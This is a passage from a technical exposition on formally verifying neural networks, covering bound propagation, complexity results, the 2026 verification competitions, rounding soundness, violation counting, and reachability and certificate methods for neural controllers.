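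The crudest method is interval arithmetic. Each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 2. This bound is true but too loose to prove the requirement, because it ignores that both units receive the same x. The first unit outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so they can't both output 1 at once.

Linear bounds preserve each unit's dependence on x. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. The first unit's output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2, and the second's is at most (−x + 1)/2. When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels, leaving y ≤ 1, which proves the requirement.

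The same construction works for any unit. If its input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. If z cannot change sign within the box, the unit is simply linear and needs no approximation. The choice of α matters. In the example, a slope of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second gives y ≥ x, and so only y ≥ −1. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is exact.

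For a network with many layers, the verifier can use a method called bound propagation. It starts at the output and replaces each unit with its linear bounds, layer by layer, until it has a bound of the form a·x + b in the network's inputs. To find the smallest value of that expression over a box, the verifier sets each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if the coefficient is negative. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that bound propagation works for any calculation made of simple steps, including one that combines a controller with equations of motion.

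Bound propagation is fast, but the gaps between the units and their linear bounds add up. The remedy is to split the box. If the verifier cuts the example at x = 0, then y equals x on the right half and −x on the left, and both halves give y ≤ 1. Here the linear bounds had already found the exact answer. They do worse on

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ½ReLU(2x) − ½ReLU(−2x),

which is zero for every x. Over the whole range, the best they can prove is y ≤ 1. After a cut at x = 0, they give exactly zero on each half.

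Branch and bound repeats this step for every box whose bound is still too loose. With few inputs, as in most controllers that read state variables, the verifier usually splits the range of an input. With thousands of inputs, it is generally better to split on a unit, creating one case where the unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. If k units can change sign within the box, there are up to 2ᵏ cases. Graphics processors help because the boxes are independent, and Li and colleagues report that one processor can handle tens of thousands at the same time.

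### Exact encodings

A verifier can also describe the units exactly and pass the problem to a general-purpose satisfiability solver. For each unit with input z and output a, the solver receives the statement "either z ≥ 0 and a = z, or z ≤ 0 and a = 0". It also receives the negation of the requirement. Any values it finds that make all the statements true are a counterexample. If it shows that no such values exist, the requirement holds.

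Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice through a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·d, a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

With d = 1 these constraints force a = z, and with d = 0 they force a = 0. If d can take any value from 0 to 1, then for l = −1 and u = 1 the last two constraints combine to give a ≤ (z + 1)/2, the straight line from the example. The fast bounds are therefore a relaxed version of the exact problem, and a solver that fixes the d variables one at a time is doing branch and bound.

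### Adversarial examples and Reluplex

Interest in such proofs grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that image classifiers with good test results can change their answer when an image is altered slightly. Such altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. Local robustness rules them out near a given input x* by requiring every input within a distance ε of x* to receive the same label as x*. To check this, a verifier subtracts each other label's score from the original label's score and tries to prove that the difference is never negative for these inputs.

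In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that extends a standard method for linear constraints to ReLU units. They tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, using ten properties that are still in use. These networks give the best advisory the lowest score. Property 2 requires that when an intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which would make it the worst option. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, 34 of the 45 networks violate this property.

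Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to a single network each, for a total of 186 problems. Ladner and colleagues note that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem, and three tools solved all 186. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

### Why the problem is hard in the worst case

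The Reluplex paper also proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode a logical puzzle. A proposed counterexample can be checked with one run of the network, but no known algorithm finds counterexamples quickly in every case.

A logical formula with true-or-false variables p, q, r and so on, made of clauses such as "p or q or not r" that must all be true, can be turned into a network. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, and its output is a sum of terms, one for each clause and one for each variable. The term for the example clause is ReLU(r − p − q). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The term for the variable p is p − ReLU(2p − 1), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and positive in between. The sum is never negative, and it reaches zero only if every input is 0 or 1 and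 every clause is true. Proving that the output is always above zero therefore amounts to proving that the formula has no solution, and deciding whether a formula has a solution is the classic NP-complete problem.

Later results show that restricting the network's shape does little to make verification easier. The construction above needs only one hidden layer, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification stays hard when such a network has only one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves the same for deep networks with one input and only four units per layer. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on finely tuned weights.

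The speed of verification is also limited. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each one. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n units, the number of regions can grow as n^(hd). *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm does essentially better in the worst case than going through the regions one by one. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the formula gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹, regions.

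Yet tools now solve the ACAS Xu problems within two minutes, and often within seconds. Worst-case hardness means only that every verifier will be slow on some networks, unless a widely held conjecture is false, and a particular network may not be one of them. A verifier rarely needs to check every region, because a single bound can cover an enormous number of them if the requirement holds by a wide margin. Tools can often solve even the logical puzzles. One set of competition problems consists of 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks much as described above, and four tools solved them all.

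The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network represents its function. A program called ReluSplitter makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more units can change sign, without altering any output. Training can make verification easier, and developers who want proofs often train for small gaps in the bounds. This reduces accuracy and is not always enough. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran the strongest available verifier on 10,000 robustness problems for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out, including 14% of the runs for one network.

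### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 verification competition. The main track contained 3,373 problems in 24 sets, and whoever proposed a set chose its time limits. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team from several universities, won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points. It combines bound propagation, automatic tuning of the slopes α, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

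The winner solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Of the 209 problems it left unsolved, 206 concerned image classifiers or an object detector. In the sets that concern control, it solved every problem:

| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
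| Safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 of 80 |
| Taxiing aircraft, with an image generator in front of the controller | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | about 70,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 150,000 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

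The control networks are small, and most have at most six inputs. But size alone doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has by far the most parameters in the table, and the winner proved all 18 of its properties, though some let only a single pixel vary. The vision transformers have about a two-thousandth as many parameters, yet the winner failed to solve more than a third of their problems. Their nonlinear steps are harder to bound than ReLU units, even though the proposers had already simplified the networks to make verification feasible. The competition's largest input, with 1.2 million numbers, appeared in six problems, and the winner returned a counterexample for each.

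The 94% is not an estimate for networks in general. Tool developers proposed many of the problem sets and could tune their tools to them. Some proposers also removed problems that a simple method could solve, which lowers the figure.

### When verifiers disagree

An auditor who relies on a verifier also relies on its code being correct. Ladner and colleagues count a tool's answer as incorrect if it claims a proof that another tool refutes with a valid counterexample, or if it reports a violation but cannot supply a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 incorrect results, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and the winning tool had one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none.

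Those counts can include false proofs, because a wrong proof is penalized only if some tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. No competitor refuted any of them, so ACT received full marks. But the proposers had removed nearly all problems with a known counterexample, and they warn that this set may not expose unsound tools. ACT also had ten incorrect results on other sets. All 200 proofs may be correct, but the competition result is weak evidence of that.

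Two kinds of problem set address this weakness. Some, such as the encoded formulas, have known answers, and others contain counterexamples that the proposers planted where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. The winner's one incorrect result came from the second kind. A more thorough solution, which the organisers name as a long-term goal, would be for a verifier to write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

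In the 2026 results, tools gave opposite verdicts on at least one of the 50 adaptive cruise control problems. α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 violations, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. Those 34 proofs and 17 violations add up to 51, so at least one problem was counted as both. The disagreement is probably due to numerical rounding, and no tool lost points for it.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

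Verifiers model the network with exact real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds after every operation, so its result depends on the order of the operations. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0 if the computer adds first, because rounding the sum drops the 1, and 1 if it subtracts first. The result also depends on the precision used, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ with the addition first is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

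A network adds up thousands of products, and parallel hardware may add them in a different order on each run, which can change the result because of rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can correctly bound the outputs of the ideal network, computed without rounding, and still fail to bound those of the deployed one. Using more digits in the verifier does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound for hardware that varies the order of operations.

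For most inputs the differences are tiny, and they matter only where a requirement barely holds. An auditor can therefore ask for a proof with a margin larger than any rounding error the product can make, which requires bounding that error for the actual chip and software. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known maximum rounding error, as a promising alternative.

Rounding also affected the competition's rules. In earlier years, the organisers accepted a counterexample if it violated the requirement to within a small tolerance. In a close case, one tool could prove the requirement while another found a counterexample that was valid only because of the tolerance, and both answers would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the permitted set, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software.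 If the output violates the requirement outright, the counterexample refutes any opposing proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points but the opposing proof stands. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference software also rounds. For an audit, the product's own software and hardware would be the more relevant reference.

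### From yes or no to a map

A single counterexample doesn't show whether a network fails on just one input or on half of the permitted inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* therefore poses the problem of counting the permitted inputs that violate the requirement. Dividing this count by the total number of permitted inputs gives the violation rate.

Any complete verifier can be turned into an exact counter, which computes the share of inputs in a box that violate a requirement. The counter first searches for a violating input, and if there is none, the share is zero. It then searches for an input that satisfies the requirement, and if there is none, the share is 100%. If both exist, the counter cuts the box in half and repeats the searches on each half. Finally, it adds up the sizes of the boxes in which every input violates the requirement.

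Counting is at least as hard as verification. In the network that encodes a formula, each input with output zero corresponds to one solution, so counting those inputs means counting the formula's solutions. That problem is #P-complete, and #P-complete problems are generally thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. In the experiments, exact counting took more than three hours for networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 units. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

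The same work proposes an approximate method, CountingProVe. It repeatedly cuts the box so that sampled violations fall about equally on both sides, keeps one side at random, and stops when the remaining piece is small enough for an exact count. It then scales the result up to the whole box and multiplies it by 2^(−β). Before this multiplication, the scaled result equals the true rate on average, so a single run overestimates the rate with a probability of at most 2^(−β). The method takes the smallest result of t runs, which is too high only if every run is too high. This has a probability of at most 2^(−βt), which is 2⁻⁷, or less than 1%, for β = 0.02 and t = 350. The result is a lower bound on the violation rate, and applying the method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound.

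For property 2 on one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe took about four hours to place the violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01%. Plain random sampling does much better if only the rate matters. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) later drew a million random inputs for the same network and property. This took 0.6 seconds and gave a rate of 0.75%, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points at the same confidence level.

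Neither figure shows where the failures occur. Marzari and colleagues wanted a list of boxes in which the requirement holds. A developer could use this list to retrain the network or to keep a machine out of the remaining states. An exact list is at least as hard to compute as an exact count, so their tool, ε-ProVe, relies on sampling. It draws 3,500 random inputs from a box and labels the box safe if they all satisfy the requirement and unsafe if they all violate it. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats the test on each part, down to a minimum size.

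If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 random inputs all miss the unsafe part is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 million. Even with 10,000 boxes, the chance that this happens in any of them is well under 0.1%. The tool can therefore guarantee with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of each "safe" box violates the requirement.

| Network | Boxes labelled safe | Share of inputs in them | Share actually safe | Time |
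|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact count) | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% (sampling estimate) | 61 s |
| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.25% (sampling estimate) | 27 s |

The map is quick to compute and misses little of the safe area. But half a percent of a box can still contain many unsafe inputs, and a machine might encounter them much of the time, because the percentages measure volume, not how often an input occurs. An auditor who needs certainty can pass each box to a sound verifier. Marzari and colleagues did this in two cases where ε-ProVe had labelled the entire input range safe, and the verifier confirmed both results. Newer methods are designed to produce more compact maps (*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, 2025) or concentrate the splitting near the boundary between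 safe and unsafe inputs (*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, 2026).

### The reach of a single proof

Local robustness proofs for images cover huge numbers of inputs, but only a tiny fraction of the images a camera can produce. An image in the CIFAR sets consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values. If every number may move up or down by one step, a single proof covers up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images, far more than could be checked one by one. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size, and an ordinary shadow changes many pixels by much more than one step. Another set of competition problems lets a robot's camera move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or angles such as 0.00025 degrees.

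Proofs for controllers that read a few state variables can cover far more of the relevant inputs. The safety certificates in the competition, for example, have to hold across the entire bounded state space. The ACAS Xu properties also cover wide ranges of positions and speeds, but each concerns a single advisory. Verifiers have settled all ten properties for these networks, yet Bak and Tran still found collisions when the networks steered an aircraft through a whole encounter.

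The proof also depends on someone having specified the right property. Local robustness requires only that the label stay the same, whether or not it is correct, so a network that misreads a stop sign can still be provably robust. Jia and Rinard could check their network for errors without guessing where they might be, because the table it was trained on gave an answer for every case. A verifier has no such reference, so it will not report a dangerous decision unless one of its properties forbids it.

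## Proving properties of the controller and the machine together

A verifier needs the machine's equations of motion as well as the network to prove anything about the closed loop. Reachability analysis uses them to follow a whole set of starting states forward for a fixed time. Certificate methods instead find a region that the machine can never leave, so the proof has no time limit.

### Following a set of states forward

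Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can get into:

1. Enclose the starting states in a simple shape, such as a box with a lower and an upper limit for each state variable.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose anywhere in that shape, for example by bound propagation.
3. Apply the equations of motion to all these states and actions, and enclose the results in a new shape.
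4. Repeat from step 2 until the time runs out.

If none of the shapes touches an unsafe state, no run from the starting box can reach one in that time. Tools for continuous motion also enclose the states between decisions, which Bak and Tran's once-a-second check did not cover.

Each shape usually contains some states that no run can reach. The next round carries these forward along with the reachable ones, so the error accumulates. Suppose a plant turns its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, and the starting box is the square from −1 to 1 in both variables. After one step the square stands on a corner, with its corners √2 (about 1.41) from the origin, so the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original. The next step turns that whole box, including the corners that no run can reach, and the new enclosure is wider by another factor of √2. After eight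 steps the true set is exactly the starting square again, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide.

Error also builds up if the verifier does not track how the action depends on the state. Take the plant x(t+1) = x(t) + ½u(t) with the policy u = −x, which halves x at every step. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does u. A verifier that keeps only these two ranges must allow for x = 1 and u = 1 occurring together, which never happens, so it computes a new range for x of −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps its range is about 58 times as wide as at the start, while the true range has shrunk by a factor of 1,024.

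Better shapes reduce both kinds of error. A zonotope is defined by a centre c and a list of vectors g₁, g₂, ..., and contains every point c + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + ... whose multipliers b lie between −1 and 1. The tool can rotate a zonotope by rotating its centre and vectors, so the first example has no error. A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the error. The tool can insert the network's linear bounds into that polynomial, which preserves the action's dependence on the state. In the second example, it would insert u = −x and get x/2.

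When the shapes are still too loose, the tool can split the starting box, as network verifiers do, and analyse each piece separately. But halving the range of each of n state variables produces 2ⁿ pieces, or 4,096 for a plant with 12 state variables.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly exercise in which developers of such tools run them on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for neural network controllers. It covers four tools and 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can also have curved sides. CROWN-Reach combines α,β-CROWN's bound propagation with Taylor models, JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

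The problems are small. No controller has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons. None has more than 12 inputs or 6 outputs, except a collision-avoidance network that scores nine advisories. The time horizons run from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 5 seconds | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s | Unresolved |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 seconds | Unresolved | No result listed | Unresolved |
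| Navigation, ordinary training | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s | Unresolved |
| Navigation, training for robustness | Proved in 2 s | Proved in 22 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Double pendulum, 1 second | Unresolved | Proved in 67 s | Proved in 825 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart, 10 seconds | Proved in 227 s, smaller starting box | Unresolved | No result listed |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 units and makes a decision every tenth of a second. The starting box allows ±0.4 metres in each position coordinate and ±0.4 metres per second in each velocity, but the angles and turning rates all start at exactly zero. The quadrotor has to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds. CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour because it split the starting box into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting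 box a hundredth as wide in each of the six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the volume. Its simulations suggested that the controller met the requirement on the full box too.

No tool has solved the docking task, although it has only four state variables and linear equations of motion. The spacecraft must keep its speed below 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance from its target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this curved speed limit, which no other benchmark has. The margin is also very small. A craft that starts 70 metres away along both axes, moving at 0.28 metres per second along each, has a speed of 0.396 and a limit of 0.403, so an enclosure that is slightly too large crosses the limit at once. JuliaReach succeeded after its developers halved the range of starting speeds, which keeps every starting speed below 0.2.

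In the navigation task, a robot has six seconds to drive around an obstacle to a goal. Developers trained two controllers with the same architecture for it. They trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning and the second by computing with sets of states, so that the network learned to behave similarly across each set. CORA proved both correct, taking 412 seconds with repeated splitting for the first and 2 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach had to cut the starting box into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. The time a proof takes therefore depends heavily on the network's training, which an auditor who arrives afterwards can't change.

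The controller has to balance a pole on a cart by making 50 decisions a second, or 500 in ten seconds, and each decision can add error. CORA's proof covers a box of starting states that is 40% as wide as intended in each of four dimensions, so it covers less than 3% of the intended volume.

CORA settled 21 of 23 problem variants, and seven of those results were violations. To prove a violation, the tool first finds a bad run by simulation and then computes rigorous bounds around that run, because rounding errors can make a simulation wrong.

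*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous year's edition, in which five tools attempted the same 12 problems. The four that returned in 2026 proved, refuted and left open essentially the same ones. The clearest change was in speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. Progress on these problems has been much slower than on verifying single decisions, where verifiers now handle far larger networks.

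### Certificates and why they need no time limit

A proof that covers five or forty seconds is of limited use for a machine that runs all day. Teuber and colleagues point out that a cruise controller's safety must not depend on the length of the trip. Computing further ahead does not solve this, because the enclosures keep growing.

The turning plant illustrates a way to avoid this problem. A circle of radius √2 around the origin is just large enough to contain the starting square. Turning a state does not change its distance from the origin, so a state inside the circle is still inside after one step. The same argument applies to every later step, so checking one step proves that the state stays in the circle forever.

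A barrier function turns this argument into something a verifier can check. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside a chosen region and negative outside. The region must contain all the starting states and no unsafe ones. As the machine moves, h must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. Well inside the region, where h is large, it may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all. It follows that h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never becomes negative, so the machine never leaves the region.

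In the earlier cruise-control example, a car needs v²/10 metres to remove a closing speed v, so a suitable barrier function is h = gap − v²/10. If the car brakes at b, the gap shrinks at the rate v and the braking distance shrinks at the rate vb/5, so

dh/dt = −v + vb/5.

Under full braking this is zero and the condition holds everywhere in the region. With α = 1 per second and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, h is 30 at a gap of 70 metres. Coasting lowers h by 20 per second, which satisfies the condition. At a gap of 50 metres h is 10, and the car must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared or harder. The auditor checks that the network brakes hard enough at every gap and closing speed in the region. Each check covers a single decision, but the requirement now includes the physics.

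Many published results concern control barrier functions, which require only that some available action satisfies the condition. Such a function proves that the machine always has a safe action available, but not that the network chooses it. Engineers often use the function in a run-time filter that corrects the network.

A Lyapunov function serves a different purpose, which is to prove that the machine settles at a target state. The function V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and every step must reduce it by at least a fixed fraction κ:

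V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where g(x) is the state that follows x in the closed loop. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. The starting states from which the machine reaches the target form the region of attraction, and the proof gives a region that lies inside it.

In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues explain how to put this into a form that a network verifier accepts. The verifier works on a box, but the region to certify is the set of states in that box where V is below some level ρ. The verifier therefore has to prove, for every state in the box, that either V is at least ρ, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. Without the last condition, a run could leave the box and enter unchecked states.

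The certified region, where a controller is proven to work, is often smaller than the region where it actually works. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a neural controller holds an iron ball at a set height in a magnetic field. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions. The Lyapunov function also decreases in many states outside the certified region, which suggests that the controller can recover from more states than the proof covers.

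### Finding a certificate

No general formula produces V or h for a nonlinear machine with a neural controller, so researchers usually train a second network as the certificate, often adjusting the controller too. They then use a verifier or a fast search to look for states where the conditions fail. They add these counterexamples to the training data and retrain until the verifier proves that none are left.

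The loop can fail after a poor first attempt because new counterexamples appear faster than training removes them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a preparatory stage. In this stage, the learner trains on states from both inside and outside its current estimate of the region of attraction, and enlarges the training box as simulated runs reach new states. For a pole on a cart, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so random sampling would have drawn nearly every state from outside the region. The certified regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Verification was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal on the systems they could verify.

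A trained network is rarely exactly zero at the target, so the Lyapunov conditions fail very close to it. The verifier therefore leaves out a small area around the target and proves that every run enters this area and stays there. This weakens the result slightly, but it is good enough for most machines.

Developers can also make the proof easier in advance. The networks in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) have a structure that guarantees V is positive away from the target, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. Certified training goes further by optimizing the verifier's own bound. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, Li and colleagues report that it produced a model five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. Training against the verifier doesn't make the final proof less valid, since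 the proof still covers every state in the region, but it could steer the network towards any bug in the verifier's code.

The systems with certificates are small. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) name two bottlenecks, the size of the certificate network and the number of state variables. Their method computes linear bounds on the network's slopes as well as its outputs, which lets it handle larger networks than general-purpose solvers can, but the number of state variables remains a bottleneck. The certificate problems in the 2026 network-verification competition had at most six inputs, and the proofs for a quadrotor with 12 state variables cover only five seconds.

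Reachability analysis can also help build a certificate. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) uses it over a short horizon to find a set of states from which some control always leads back into the set. Induction then extends the guarantee to all time.

### Keeping the network inside a proved envelope

For some machines, control engineers have already worked out which actions are safe. VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, reuses that work by starting from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them.

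*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* gives a simple example. A car at position p picks a velocity v and keeps it for at most T seconds, and its position must never become negative. The envelope permits any v with p + vT ≥ 0. If the car is ten metres from the boundary and T = 0.5 seconds, it may approach at up to 20 metres per second. Every permitted choice keeps p at zero or above, so a sequence of permitted choices of any length is safe. The engineer proves this once with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, using a logic for programs that interact with physical motion, and the proof covers the infinitely many controllers that pick only permitted velocities.

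The next step is to show that a particular network stays within the envelope. VerSAILLE uses the envelope to derive a formula that defines the permitted outputs for each input. A network verifier then checks that the network satisfies this formula for every state in the invariant. For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking, and it permits coasting or accelerating when the gap and speeds meet certain conditions.

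Those conditions contain squares and products, such as the braking distance v²/10, but ordinary network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A second method, Mosaic, replaces the curves these nonlinear terms describe with straight pieces, passes the resulting problems to an ordinary verifier, and checks each apparent counterexample against the exact curve. It also groups the problems so that the verifier does not analyse the same inputs repeatedly. In the collision-avoidance study, a simpler way of dividing the formula could have produced up to 39 trillion problems, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

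The cruise-control checks took between 47 and 300 seconds. The harder collision-avoidance study covered eight networks that issue climb and descend advisories to pilots, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". It assumed that the intruder was in level flight. The networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed. Listing all their failures took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network and produced between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs for each. In one failure, the system has advised the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, then advises a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

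These networks, with 270 ReLU units each, are the largest the team had verified. The method also requires that someone has already proved a suitable envelope. Airborne collision avoidance and cruise control have one, but a robot hand folding laundry does not. The proof can succeed only if the network is safe, and Teuber and colleagues say the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of controllers that are safe without a time limit.

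### A trial on a gliding drone

Benchmarks may favour problems that the tools can handle, so attempts to verify a controller for a new machine are informative. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025) tried to verify the controller of a glider a few centimetres across, modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. Swarms of such gliders could monitor weather or pollution. The controller shifts the glider's centre of mass every half second to keep it on a straight sloping path. The controller is a tiny neural network, with six inputs and hidden layers of six, four and one units.

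The team wanted to prove that from any starting state, the glider eventually comes close to the path and stays there. None of the tools could prove this. CORA can only analyze a limited time span, and the network verifier Marabou cannot model equations of motion. Theorem provers such as KeYmaera X can handle unlimited time but not aerodynamics this complicated. The team therefore split the task into a requirement on individual decisions and a closed-loop requirement with a time limit.

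The first property required the network to pitch the glider down whenever it is more than a certain distance above the path, and up whenever it is more than that distance below. The proofs succeeded only for distances between 27 and 46 units, depending on the network and the side of the path. The horizontal positions in the training data cover only about 41 units. The team judged the guaranteed region too wide to be useful.

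For the closed loop, CORA could not process the full equations, which have far more nonlinear terms than any ARCH-COMP benchmark. Even after the team simplified them, the computed sets grew uncontrollably unless the starting set was small and the time steps were a hundredth of a second. Some computations took more than eight hours. The final result covers starting heights between 1.43 and 4.29 units, with the other five state variables starting at exact values. A network trained to withstand small changes in its inputs provably ended within 2 units of the path after 20 seconds, and the ordinary network did not. Kessler and colleagues caution that part of this difference may come from how accurately each network had learned the task.

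A real glider never starts with five of its six state variables at exact values, so this proof covers practically none of its flights. The obstacle to a broader proof was the aerodynamics, not the size of the controller, which has 11 hidden units. The model of the glider included neither turbulence nor sideways motion.

### When the plant differs from its model

All these proofs are about equations that model the machine. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) makes the usual assumptions that a known function gives the next state from the current state and action, and that the policy receives the state itself. Neither assumption holds exactly on a real machine.

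Benchmark models can be far from any real machine. The aeroplane in ARCH-COMP has a mass of 1 and moments of inertia of 1, and its equations treat the aerodynamic forces as part of the forces that the controller commands. Small modelling choices can also change whether a property holds. Three tools proved that a controller that updates its torque every 0.05 seconds, and holds it constant in between, brings a pendulum into a required range of angles within half a second. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as updating continuously, and in that model a simulated run from one corner of the starting box misses the range. An auditor therefore has to know how often the real controller updates and how long its commands take to reach the motor.

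Verification researchers reply that a proof can include a margin for whatever the model leaves out. They usually add a disturbance w to the model's equations and prove the property for every w within stated bounds. Li and colleagues give a condition for doing this with a Lyapunov function V. If each step multiplies V by at most 1 − κ and the disturbance adds at most ν, then from any state with V at most ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν. This is no more than ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, a machine that starts with V ≤ 1 stays within that limit if no disturbance adds more than 0.1 to V per step.

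The bound on the disturbance has to be realistic, but wider bounds make the proof harder. In the ARCH-COMP benchmark with a simple car, the disturbance to the acceleration is at most 0.0001. JuliaReach also treats the disturbance as constant during a run, so its proof does not cover one that changes direction.

Errors in the model's parameters can invalidate a proof that has no margin for them. The barrier function for the cruise controller was based on braking at 5 metres per second squared. On a wet road the same car might manage only 4, and removing a closing speed of 20 metres per second would take 50 metres instead of 40. A car closing at that speed with a gap of 45 metres would be inside the proved region, but it would hit the car in front at about 6 metres per second even if it braked fully at once. A proof that used 4 would hold for any car and road that allow at least that much braking,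 but it would require a longer following distance on dry roads.

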